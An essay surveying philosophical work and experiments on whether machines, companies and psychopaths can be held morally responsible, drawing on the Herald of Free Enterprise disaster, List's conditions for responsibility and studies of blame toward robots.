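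If blame is just feedback that improves behaviour, pressing the button seems to be a way of blaming the thermostat. Altehenger and Menges think machines could in principle respond to blame itself. A system might recognise angry comments and pass them to a human supervisor who reprograms it, or it might train on a large collection of blaming responses and then update itself. In some ways it would be a better target of blame than a person, because it would not give in to temptation when it knew the right thing to do and, if well designed, would not respond by blaming somebody else.

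But treating blame only as a tool leaves out whether its target has done anything wrong. The family might also press the button because a visiting grandmother likes a warm room. The signal and its effect would be the same, although nobody thought the thermostat had done anything wrong. Similarly, a manager might improve a whole office by publicly scolding a trainee who has made no mistake. On this account, the scolding would be as good an instance of blame as any other, but we would ordinarily say that the trainee was not to blame. Wallace objected to consequentialist accounts on these lines, and Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, acknowledges the objection that such accounts do not fully explain our attitudes and may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else.

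Schmitz and Bryson (2025) raise a more practical objection in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, one that a consequentialist should take seriously. Human aversions to losing status, money or liberty are permanent, and institutions can rely on them. Engineers can easily design a machine to respond to incentives, but that response is just as easy to remove. A visitor who restores the thermostat's factory settings erases everything it learned from the family. Blaming such a device is at most a way of adjusting it, and the adjustment lasts only as long as whoever controls the settings allows.

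### Arguments for holding machines responsible

Some philosophers nevertheless think that we should give machines a larger place in our moral practices. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do so by separating moral agency from responsibility. They propose three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system changes its state in response to a stimulus.
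- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the set of features an observer chooses to describe, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. The ordinary thermostat is interactive, but it neither changes unprompted nor revises its rules. The thermostat with the button is also adaptable. If it has a hidden clock that lowers the target at ten every night, an observer who tracks only the temperature and the button will see it change by itself. At that level of abstraction, it seems to meet all three criteria.

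Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent's goodness by a threshold on the observed features. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. It needs neither free will nor mental states. Suppose the threshold is that the baby's room must stay above 14 degrees. If the learning thermostat ever switches the boiler off and lets the room fall below that, it is evil, even if a prankster had been pressing its buttons. The definition allows no excuses, which suggests that it defines something other than what we usually mean by a moral failing. But it lets us identify a dangerous system without first settling whether it has a mind.

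*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, objects that the user's level of abstraction is the wrong one for judging responsibility. At the designer's level, we can see the table of rules that controls the machine. If the machine cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. For example, a family may think their thermostat decided to change the temperature at ten o'clock, but the designer can see that the change was scheduled.

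Schmitz and Bryson disagree with Floridi and Sanders less than the word "evil" suggests. As Schmitz and Bryson report, Floridi and Sanders hold that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible, and they propose ways to censure those that misbehave: monitor and modify them, move them to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or delete them. The equivalents for a thermostat are to adjust it, unplug it or throw it away, which owners already do without any theory of moral agency. Schmitz and Bryson compare such censure to swatting a fly, which nobody regards as holding the fly responsible. They worry more that officials who treat a machine as a moral agent may stop looking for the person who chose it. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears this way an "ethics sink".

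Tigard starts from how we hold one another responsible. He adopts Shoemaker's division into attributability, answerability and accountability, and argues that a machine might qualify for one of these without the others. For instance, a system that can supply the grounds for its decisions might be answerable in some sense, even if it has no regard for anybody. He also notes that we fine corporations even though they probably don't respond to punishment as people do.

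It is less clear how much of our ordinary notion of responsibility this proposal preserves. Calling a thermostat unreliable attributes a lasting trait to it, but not a bad character, since we grade kettles and knives in the same way. Tigard admits that his mechanisms for holding machines responsible depart from the robust responsibility we ascribe to humans. On that reading, he and the sceptics can agree about what to do with a faulty machine while disagreeing about whether the word "responsibility" applies.

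Altehenger and Menges make a bolder claim about blame itself. They set aside the question whether any machine is blameworthy and ask whether blaming one could do any good. They consider only AI systems that meet List's conditions for intentional agency, and they go through the functions that philosophers have assigned to blame. They reject retribution, both because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer and because blame probably cannot harm a machine. Changing the machine's behaviour may become possible, as described above. The other functions depend less on the machine:

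- Conversation: people can discuss what was wrong with the self-driving car's priorities, and sharpen their own moral thinking, even if the car cannot take part.
- Protest: pedestrians can stand up for their own safety by objecting to the car's priorities.
- Signalling: an onlooker who reacts angrily shows others which norms she is committed to.
- Managing relationships: people who have relied on a system can withdraw their trust when it fails to meet the standards they expected of it.

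To illustrate signalling, Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects on the spot shows solidarity with the people it has ignored, and she may have no chance to confront the company that built it. To illustrate the role of relationships, they replace Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system whose main task is drawing up the staff plan. One day it starts to prioritise hunting for bargains online, the plans go wrong, and the household decides to stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges count this as a form of blame, following T. M. Scanlon's view that blame modifies a relationship in response to someone's failings.

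They conclude that we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. They accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy. They also take seriously the objection that blaming a machine may let a designer or company off too lightly, and reply that in such cases we should sometimes blame only the company. In other cases, nobody else may be at fault, or supporting a victim immediately may matter more.

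The argument establishes that angry words about a machine can be useful, but its account of protest and signalling seems to apply equally to ordinary appliances. A mother who curses the broken thermostat in front of her shivering children also shows them that their comfort matters to her, and she need not think that it wronged them. A household that gives up on the AI butler is doing the same thing as a family that stops trusting its thermostat and buys a new one. If these responses are blame, then we have always blamed appliances, and we still need to explain what we hold against people but not against appliances. The robot waiter is a stronger case because the diner's objection is a moral one, but it would be just as strong if she addressed it to the restaurant.

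### Experiments on blaming robots

Many people say they blame machines, whatever philosophers recommend. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that across several early experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. Some of the experiments used the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants thought it less wrong for a machine than for a human to divert the trolley, and they blamed a machine more than a human for doing nothing.

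In a later version, the agent was a human, a human-like robot, a mechanical robot with wheels and arms, or an AI in a box. Participants judged all four agents' actions equally wrong. They blamed the human-like robot about as much as the human, but they blamed the less human-looking machines more for the same failure to save the larger number.

Stuart and Kneer used a farming scenario instead of a trolley problem. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read a short story in which "Jarvis" spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "which can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made many people seriously ill or a rainy season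 prevented any harm. This made twelve versions, each read by about 43 people. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly between the employee, the company and the robot. The robot received somewhat less blame than the other two, but when it knew about the pollution, its average blame rating was still above the middle of the scale. Participants could also say that the robot merely "knew", in quotation marks, or had information about the pollution, but they did not prefer these more cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the human. Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that people attribute knowledge to robots quite literally. However, participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew, which weakens this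 evidence.

Earlier research had found that people tend to blame human beings more when a risk leads to harm, but participants blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suggest that when there are real victims, people want to find a human who will answer for the harm. The effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and missed the usual threshold when it did not (p = 0.078), so it needs replication. If it is real, a machine that learns from blame might, as Stuart and Kneer point out, learn to prefer situations in which it risks harming people.

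Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, then varied the robot's abilities. They recruited 374 people and analysed responses from 347. In this version Jarvis was always a robot and always aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated one had those concepts too, could use language, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated also had something like emotions. It had learned "distress", for example, from a low battery or an overheated motor.

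Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the others, and were much less willing to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Adding emotions made no significant difference. This fits the moral understanding explanation quite well, since people seem to hold a robot to account only if they think it has some idea of what harm is. But the middle robot had several abilities that the simplest one lacked, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

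Kneer and Stuart also found that participants judged the company more reckless, and its conduct more wrong, when it had put the simplest robot in charge. They suggest that people shift blame from the company to the machine as the machine becomes more capable. But the difference in how much participants blamed the company narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the experiment only weakly supports this suggestion.

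Participants rated the use of the fertiliser about equally wrong for all three robots, including the one they hardly blamed. Kneer and Stuart find this puzzling because there may then be a wrong action for which nobody is to blame. One possible explanation is that "wrong" can refer to a breach of either of the two kinds of norm. It was wrong for Jarvis to use the fertiliser in the sense that a robot managing a farm ought not to poison the neighbours, just as it is wrong for a thermostat to let the pipes freeze. People can believe this without believing that the robot has wronged anybody.

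### What people's reactions can show

These findings do refute the philosopher Robert Sparrow's prediction that "we typically baulk" at the idea that machines could be morally responsible, since many people in these experiments did not baulk. The results may also help predict how jurors or customers will react to an accident, and whether a company could benefit from making its product sound more intelligent.

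People's willingness to blame a robot doesn't show that blame is fitting. Stuart and Kneer themselves suggest that people may be mistakenly sliding from Dennett's intentional stance into thinking that the robot has a mind that can be guilty. If every participant in a survey thought that whales were fish, we would learn only how people use the word "fish". Blame differs from biology if Strawson is right that responsibility depends on our practices, but a few ratings of an imaginary robot are not a practice. Someone who ticks 5 out of 7 for "blame" may feel no resentment and mean only that the robot caused the pollution.

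The experiments provide even less evidence about actual machines, because the participants had to take the robot's abilities from the story. They accepted that Jarvis understood human health because Kneer and Stuart had written that it did, whereas somebody would have to find out whether a real machine does.

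## A ferry company and the conditions for being held responsible

Philosophers considered companies as non-human wrongdoers well before they considered robots. A company can act and do great harm, although no single mind makes its decisions. Philip Pettit and Christian List asked what would make such an agent a fitting target of blame. Pettit used the example of a ferry company, and List later applied their answer to AI systems.

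### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with her bow doors open. As she picked up speed, the sea poured onto the car deck, an open space running the length of the ship, and she capsized within minutes. That September, the official inquiry confirmed 188 deaths. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the final toll as 193.

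Several of the crew had made mistakes. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were closed, thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and left for the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from there. Under the company's system, he assumed the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

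Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, criticised these men but also found serious faults in the company's management. A sister ship had sailed with her doors open in 1983. Captains had since asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore had treated the request as a joke. The directors had given little thought to what orders they needed to give to keep their ships safe. Sheen concluded, in words that List quotes, that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

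Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. At the trial in 1990, the judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, which had been in doubt in English law. But the prosecution had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "controlling mind" was personally guilty, and it could not combine the failings of several managers. The judge directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two. BTW Media notes that this outcome reflected the criminal law and the evidence it required, and did not overturn the inquiry's findings about management. In 2007, Parliament created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends on how an organisation manages its activities.

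### Why Pettit blamed the company

If one man had owned the ferries, laughed at his captains' warnings and never asked who checked the doors, we would blame him severely for the deaths. Pettit thought that each individual in the actual case deserved much less blame than that. List describes this shortfall as a responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense. Pettit's solution was to hold the company responsible as well, for instance by targeting its assets or its permission to operate.

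Blaming the company does not clear the people in it. According to List, members share responsibility for what a company does to the extent that they carry out its decisions knowingly and willingly, authorise them, or design the organisation that makes them. The chief officer's role was to carry out decisions, and the directors' roles were to authorise them and design the organisation. List sees no reason why these shares must always add up to the blame a single person would bear for doing the same thing.

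The *Herald* is an imperfect example of this. The trial shows a gap in legal liability, but a manager who mocked a sensible safety request seems to deserve a good deal of moral blame, whatever the jury was told to do. It is also unclear whether blame comes in amounts that should add up to a certain total. Pettit's argument is more convincing when a company reaches a bad decision that most of its directors thought was wrong.

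### How a board can overrule its own directors

Suppose the three directors of a ferry company are considering a request for door lights. They agree to turn it down if, and only if, the existing routine is safe enough and the money would prevent more accidents if spent elsewhere. They then vote as follows.

| | Is the routine safe enough? | Is the money better spent elsewhere? | Turn down the lights? |
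|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but by majority vote the board accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The board could let the vote on the conclusion decide, but then it would fit the lights while officially believing that it had no good reason to. If it wants to act on its stated reasons, it can vote only on the premises and apply its rule. It will then decide against the lights, although two of the three directors think it should fit them.

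With a third premise, the board can even reach a decision that every director opposes. Suppose the directors will reject the lights only if the lights are also unreliable. A accepts the first two premises, B the first and third, and C the second and third. Each premise wins by two votes to one, so the company rejects the lights, although every director thinks it should fit them. If a ship then sinks, each director can truthfully say that the decision went against his judgement.

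A real board would probably notice such an odd result and vote again. The result is more likely to go unnoticed when different committees settle the premises months apart. Even then the directors may share some blame, since they agreed to the procedure and at least one of them misjudged the routine. But the company, following its own rules, has reached a judgement that none of them holds, so there is some point in asking the company to defend it.

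Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, try to find an individual to hold responsible instead. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have guaranteed its prevention, whatever others did. Suppose that 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and that factories A and B have 20 kg each. A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and B decides after seeing A's choice. If A dumps, neither is responsible by this definition, because B can no longer save the fish, and A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have dumped after A held back.

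However, if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that when a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, and the outcome breaks a rule, at least one agent is responsible at some level, though that level may be as high as the number of agents. A manager who leaves it unclear who must check the doors may have second-order responsibility.

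Part of the gap in the factory example comes from the strict definition, since most people would blame A for pouring poison into a river. But the example suggests that before blaming a company as a whole, we should ask who could have made sure somebody would be answerable.

List also has a more general reason for treating some companies as agents. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to the firms themselves, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if we can explain an organisation's behaviour only by treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one. Pedestrians on the same street do not form an agent, because we can explain what each of them does separately.

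### Three conditions and four candidates

None of this shows that the company is blameworthy. List warns against inferring that something is responsible merely because holding it responsible would fill a gap. If a hurricane destroys a town and no human being is much to blame, the hurricane does not become blameworthy because people would like somebody to answer for the damage. He therefore proposes conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

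- Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or at least reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control required for choosing between its options.

Knowledge and control are close to the two traditional conditions on blame for an act. Moral agency is an extra requirement, which minimal agents don't meet. Moral agents are usually also what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that we can challenge their conduct with reasons and they can answer with reasons. A ferry company can do this, though a dog can't. If passengers write to complain that its ships leave port without a check on the doors, the company can defend its practice, or it can admit that they are right and issue new orders.

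The reasons passengers give must be able to affect what the company does, beyond prompting a reply. If its complaints office answers every letter politely but nobody with any authority reads the letters, the passengers are not really in a conversation with the company.

The conditions apply to four candidates as follows. The AI system is an imaginary one that decides when ferries may leave port.

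| | Moral agency | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it represents only a temperature | No: it cannot tell whether anyone is in the room | Very little: its settings fix every response |
| Dog | No: it cannot judge that biting is wrong | Partial: it sees the postman, but does not know what it owes him | Some: it can learn to hold back |
| Ferry company | Yes, if it has working procedures for judging its conduct and changing it | Yes: its captains had reported the danger | Yes: it could fit lights and change its orders |
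| AI system | Disputed | Yes, if it has a camera on the doors and data about the risks | Yes, if it can keep a ship in port, unless its design undermines its control |

The company's knowledge need not be in any one person's head. If a captain's warning is in the files, the company has reasonable access to it even if no director has read it.

Moral agency is harder to establish, and the *Herald* case raises a problem for List. His evidence that companies can be moral agents is that well-organised ones have compliance departments and ethics committees. A company that was careless from top to bottom may have had nothing of the kind. If its managers had no way of turning a warning into a decision, it would seem *less* fit for blame than a well-run rival, because of the very fault we want to blame it for. List and Pettit offer a partial answer, which they call a developmental rationale. We can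 hold an organisation responsible partly so that it will develop the capacities that responsibility requires, much as parents do with a teenager. List also wants regulators to prevent the problem by barring powerful organisations from operating until they have suitable procedures.

Engineers can give the AI system the camera and the power to stop a ship, but it is less clear how anyone could tell that the system judges right from wrong. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) sets a fairly low standard. Suppose several people claim the same resource, and a system divides it, taking account of their needs and the harm of going without. If we can infer a grasp of harm and fairness from how it treats the possible outcomes, Laukyte thinks we can analyse its behaviour as we would that of an agent with real moral concepts, whether or not it has mental states. This resembles Dennett's approach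 to agency.

List holds that successful interpretation is only evidence of agency, which suggests a stricter standard. By analogy, fair-looking allocations would be evidence of moral judgement, but we would still need to rule out other explanations, such as a fixed formula that somebody else chose. In 2021, he did not think any existing AI system was a moral agent, but he saw electronic hardware as no barrier to moral agency in principle.

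### Whether a company borrows its conscience

A company employs people who can consider whether its conduct is wrong, so the company can consider this too. This suggests that the comparison with AI fails on the most important point, since a machine has no members who could consider the question for it.

List considers this objection and replies that a company's moral agency depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not on where that capacity comes from. Different mechanisms can produce conversability, just as agency can exist in brains, computers and organisations. An AI system would need a different mechanism from a company's, and he concedes that building it would be difficult.

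His reply shows that the lack of human members does not rule out moral agency, but it also reduces what we can learn about machines from companies. Every company that has answered a moral complaint did so through human beings who understood it. The corporate case therefore shows that an organisation can pass moral understanding on from its members to its decisions, but not that something without such members can have that understanding. List suggests that we can regard group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware, which would make corporate responsibility an existing example of AI responsibility. Even if we accept this description, the example still depends on the human beings in the company.

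### Engineered and manipulated agents

A second objection would apply even to a machine that could discuss right and wrong as well as any adult. Hakli and Mäkelä raise such an objection in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. Their argument against robot autonomy relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that whether people are autonomous depends partly on their history.

In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a tireless philosopher who came to value hard work through her own choices over many years. Her colleague Beth is more easy-going, until brainwashers secretly give her values just like Ann's overnight. The two now think and choose in the same way, but Mele argues that Beth's new values are not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to decide what to care about. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's engineered history deprives it of autonomy in a similar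 way. They add that such a robot cannot share the blame as part of a human-machine team either.

*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) makes a related argument by distinguishing two ways one person can manipulate another. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly arranges Y's circumstances so that everything Y can do will hurt Z. If Y freely chooses to steal Z's savings, Y may still be responsible, because Y wanted to. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks a machine is in this second position, because its design determines what it wants as well as what it can do.

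A company also has a design, which consists of its founding documents and policies. But its directors can change its goals based on values that do not come from those documents. Courtenage concludes that a company's design controls it only partly, which is not enough to excuse it. On this view, a company's human members give it both moral understanding and a partly free will.

Courtenage argues that a machine could not escape its design by making random choices either, because the designer decided that the machine should obey its random number generator. Rewriting its own program would not help, because the machine would choose each change by standards that came from the original design.

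This last argument seems to rule out human responsibility too. A woman who rejects the religion in which she grew up may do so because her parents also taught her to be honest about evidence. If responsibility required people to assess their values from outside everything that formed them, nobody would be responsible. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently general design might control a machine so weakly that the machine could be responsible, but does not say how weak the control would have to be.

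It also matters whether the designer intended the result. In the manipulation cases, X gives Y exactly the desires X intends. An engineer who trains a system on thousands of examples may produce priorities she neither planned nor knows about, so she is not much like a manipulator. Mele's view still counts against the system's autonomy, because an agent can acquire values in a way that bypasses its own judgement even if nobody planned them. But human beings do not choose their earliest values either. Someone who thinks that history matters has to explain why childhood can lead to autonomy and training cannot.

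List says little about an agent's origins. He compares designers to parents, who play a large part in making their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison shows that a designer need not be to blame for everything a machine does, but not that the machine itself could be to blame. Hakli and Mäkelä deny that it could, and List cites them as opponents without answering their argument. Courtenage is wrong to say that List judges agency purely by observable behaviour, but Courtenage's main objection does not depend on that mistake, because List's three conditions do not mention an agent's history.

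### List's licensing rule

List thinks regulators should license autonomous AI systems for high-stakes use only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do. This proposal does not require a machine to meet the three conditions itself. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and the system or its representative might also need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. List wants to stop people from handing a dangerous decision to a machine and then escaping liability because "the algorithm did it".

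He describes two ways to build a system that could qualify by itself. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which would make its compliance easier to check in advance, but nobody has written down morality in full. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, much as systems are trained to read chest X-rays. That might capture human moral judgement better, but would make the system's reliability harder to verify. List also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident.

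*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that his rule is too strict. A diagnostic system might make fewer mistakes than doctors without being able to reason morally. Regulators can monitor such a system and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, so banning it until it is a moral agent would harm patients greatly for little benefit.

This objection alone does not defeat List's rule, which also lets a system without moral agency operate if somebody else accepts liability for it. The reply therefore argues against this alternative too. A responsibility gap arises only when the people involved are not fully to blame, so making one of them liable for everything imposes a burden she does not deserve. Company directors at least belong to the organisation whose debts they might have to pay, but when a medical system goes on learning after its sale, the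 programmer may no longer be able to supervise it, and the hospital may not notice every change. If the developer's company pays, that is ordinary corporate liability and requires no new principle for AI. The reply argues instead for a no-fault insurance scheme, at least for medical AI, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable for harm that was not their fault.

The charge of unfairness is strongest if regulators pick someone to hold responsible after the accident, and weaker if a manufacturer had already accepted the condition in return for a licence, bought insurance and included the cost in the price. List argues that strict liability, the duty to pay even without fault, would encourage owners and operators to make their systems safe and to insure against the remaining risk. The reply anticipates part of this defence, but argues that List still has to say who could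 fairly be asked to accept such a condition.

The insurance scheme would pay a patient whose tumour the system missed, but it would not by itself give her anyone to ask why. A legal representative could at least have a duty to investigate and explain. Like most adults, he would be fit to be held responsible in general, but by List's own conditions he would not be to blame for the diagnosis if he had no control over it.

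## Psychopaths, a robot without consciousness, and whether moral competence needs feeling

A company can take moral complaints seriously because it employs people who understand them. Psychopaths seem not to understand such complaints, although they can plan, talk and argue as well as anyone. Researchers usually identify psychopaths with a checklist of twenty traits, such as callousness, lack of remorse, superficial charm and impulsiveness. An interviewer scores each trait 0, 1 or 2, and a common threshold for psychopathy is 30 out of 40.

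In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) collects remarks that such prisoners made to interviewers. A rapist said he did not really understand his victims' fear: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." A man who had conned and robbed elderly women thought they had got their money's worth from his attentions. Another prisoner felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

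All of these men were intentional agents who used violence or charm to get what they wanted. Many psychopaths plan badly beyond the short term (one prisoner intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, without qualifications for any of them), but some pursue their plans successfully for years. They may lack moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and to act on them because they are moral reasons. Good moral performance, which is morally acceptable behaviour whatever produces it, is not enough to show moral competence. For example, a prisoner may help other inmates only to impress the parole board.

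### Three accounts of moral competence

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness. On their account, a person is responsible for an act only if the process that produced it is her own and responds to reasons. The process must be receptive, so that she recognises reasons to act differently, and reactive, so that she can act on them.

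Fischer and Ravizza demand much more receptivity than reactivity. The person has to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. If she thinks that a widow's poverty is a reason not to steal £10 from her, she should also think it a reason not to steal £100. Reactivity requires only that in some possible situation she would have a good reason to do otherwise and would act on it. A thief who knows why he should leave the widow alone, but robs her anyway, is therefore responsible, provided that some good reason would have stopped him.

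A psychopathic thief would probably have stopped for a policeman. Fischer and Ravizza infer from any such reaction that the same process could have reacted to other reasons, but this inference seems too strong. Alfred Mele describes a man with such severe agoraphobia that he will not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. His fear of fire does not show that he could have gone to the wedding, and the thief's fear of arrest does not show that he could have stopped for the widow's sake.

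In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace bases accountability on a person's general powers rather than on the process behind a particular act. To be accountable, she must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons, and to govern her behaviour by them. She keeps these powers when she is not using them, as a good swimmer keeps her ability to swim while sitting on the beach. He thinks it is fair to hold her to moral demands because she has these powers.

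Susan Wolf argues in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) that a responsible person must be able to tell right from wrong. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and comes to imprison and torture people on a whim, as his father did. JoJo does what he wants and, on reflection, approves of his desires. Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. Nothing in the story implies that JoJo lacks emotion. He may love his father and grieve for his friends, so a lack of feeling is not the only thing that can leave someone unable to tell right from wrong.

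These accounts overlap with one another and with List's condition of moral agency. A psychopath might fail all of them, depending partly on what he knows about morality. Psychologists have tried to find this out by experiment.

### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventions. Psychologists test this by asking whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in authority permitted it. Children agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong.

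In 1995 James Blair gave such a test to patients in psychiatric hospitals who fell into the legal category of psychopathic disorder. He compared ten who had high psychopathy scores with ten who did not. He told them short stories in which, for example, one child hit another or a child talked in class. He then asked whether the act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential.

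The comparison patients drew the usual distinction, but the psychopathic patients did not. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair's explanation was that people normally learn the distinction by empathising with victims, which psychopaths do not do.

Blair's patients, though, said that even talking in class was wrong *whatever* the teacher allowed. If psychopaths see every rule as a mere convention, they should say that even hitting is fine when the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the patients were trying to look reformed because they hoped for early release. Levy notes that one could also take the result to mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

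In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners with varying psychopathy scores, and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison, to sort a list of acts. To keep participants from making a good impression by condemning everything, they told them that exactly half of the acts were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

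This result weakens Blair's considerably. His sample was less than a fifth as large, so a few unusual patients could have produced the difference. More importantly, the difference disappeared once participants had nothing to gain by judging severely. If Blair's patients were exaggerating, as he thought, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

But the later test was also easier. Suppose a list contains ten acts, and five of them break mere conventions. Someone who can pick out those five will get the other five right without thinking about them. Levy also objects that the question had changed. Blair asked his patients whether *they* thought an act was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners what normal people would think. An anthropologist can answer such questions about a community's rules without accepting any of them. Levy reports that intelligence explained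 54 per cent of the variation in performance, which is unsurprising if participants were working out how other people use the word "wrong". Higher scores on the part of the checklist that measures emotional traits did predict worse performance.

Other studies also suggest that psychopaths know the rules better than they care about them. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) compared 115 teenage boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores. Under normal rules, the boys with high scores distinguished moral from conventional transgressions as well as the others did, but they tended to see both as more permissible. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas in which harming someone would serve a greater good. Those with more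 psychopathic traits were no more likely to call the harm acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would do it. This looks like a failure to react to reasons they recognised, though the participants were students describing imaginary choices.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders differed from other offenders in moral judgement itself, judging accidental harms more leniently. For example, if a man gives his friend cake without knowing that it contains nuts, and she nearly dies, he meant no harm but she suffered badly. Young and colleagues attribute the leniency to a failure to appreciate what the victim goes through.

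*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a study of online workers that directly addressed the problem of the anthropologist. The researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. People high in psychopathy seemed to differ from people low in it both in what they thought society accepts and in their own standards.

Psychopaths therefore seem to know most of what other people count as wrong. It is less clear that they see another person's suffering as a reason not to cause it. Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity and Wallace's power to grasp moral reasons both require this.

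### Whether to blame a psychopath

Levy argues that we should largely excuse many psychopaths even if they know the rules. On his view, an act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent knows of them but disregards them, and least when the agent does not register them at all. Someone who understands why his victim's terror matters and goes ahead anyway disregards a moral reason. A psychopath may also notice the terror and ignore it, but according to Levy he is not disregarding a moral reason, because he has never seen the terror as one.

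To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by failing to help hunt an escaped slave. The man does this because he does not see the rule as binding on him, not because he opposes slavery, and he sees the rule against assault in the same way. Levy concludes that if the man's ignorance excuses him in one case, it seems to excuse him in the other. The comparison is not quite fair, however. The man did nothing wrong by leaving the slave alone, so he needs no excuse for it. But when he assaults someone, he can see that his victim is in pain.

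Matthew Talbert and other philosophers think psychopaths can be blamed for the judgements they act on. A psychopath who knows that he is hurting a woman, and decides that her pain is no reason to stop, has judged that her interests do not count. That judgement is contemptuous even if he was incapable of a better one, so she has good reason to resent it. A thermostat makes no such judgement, so the argument does not imply that thermostats can be blamed too.

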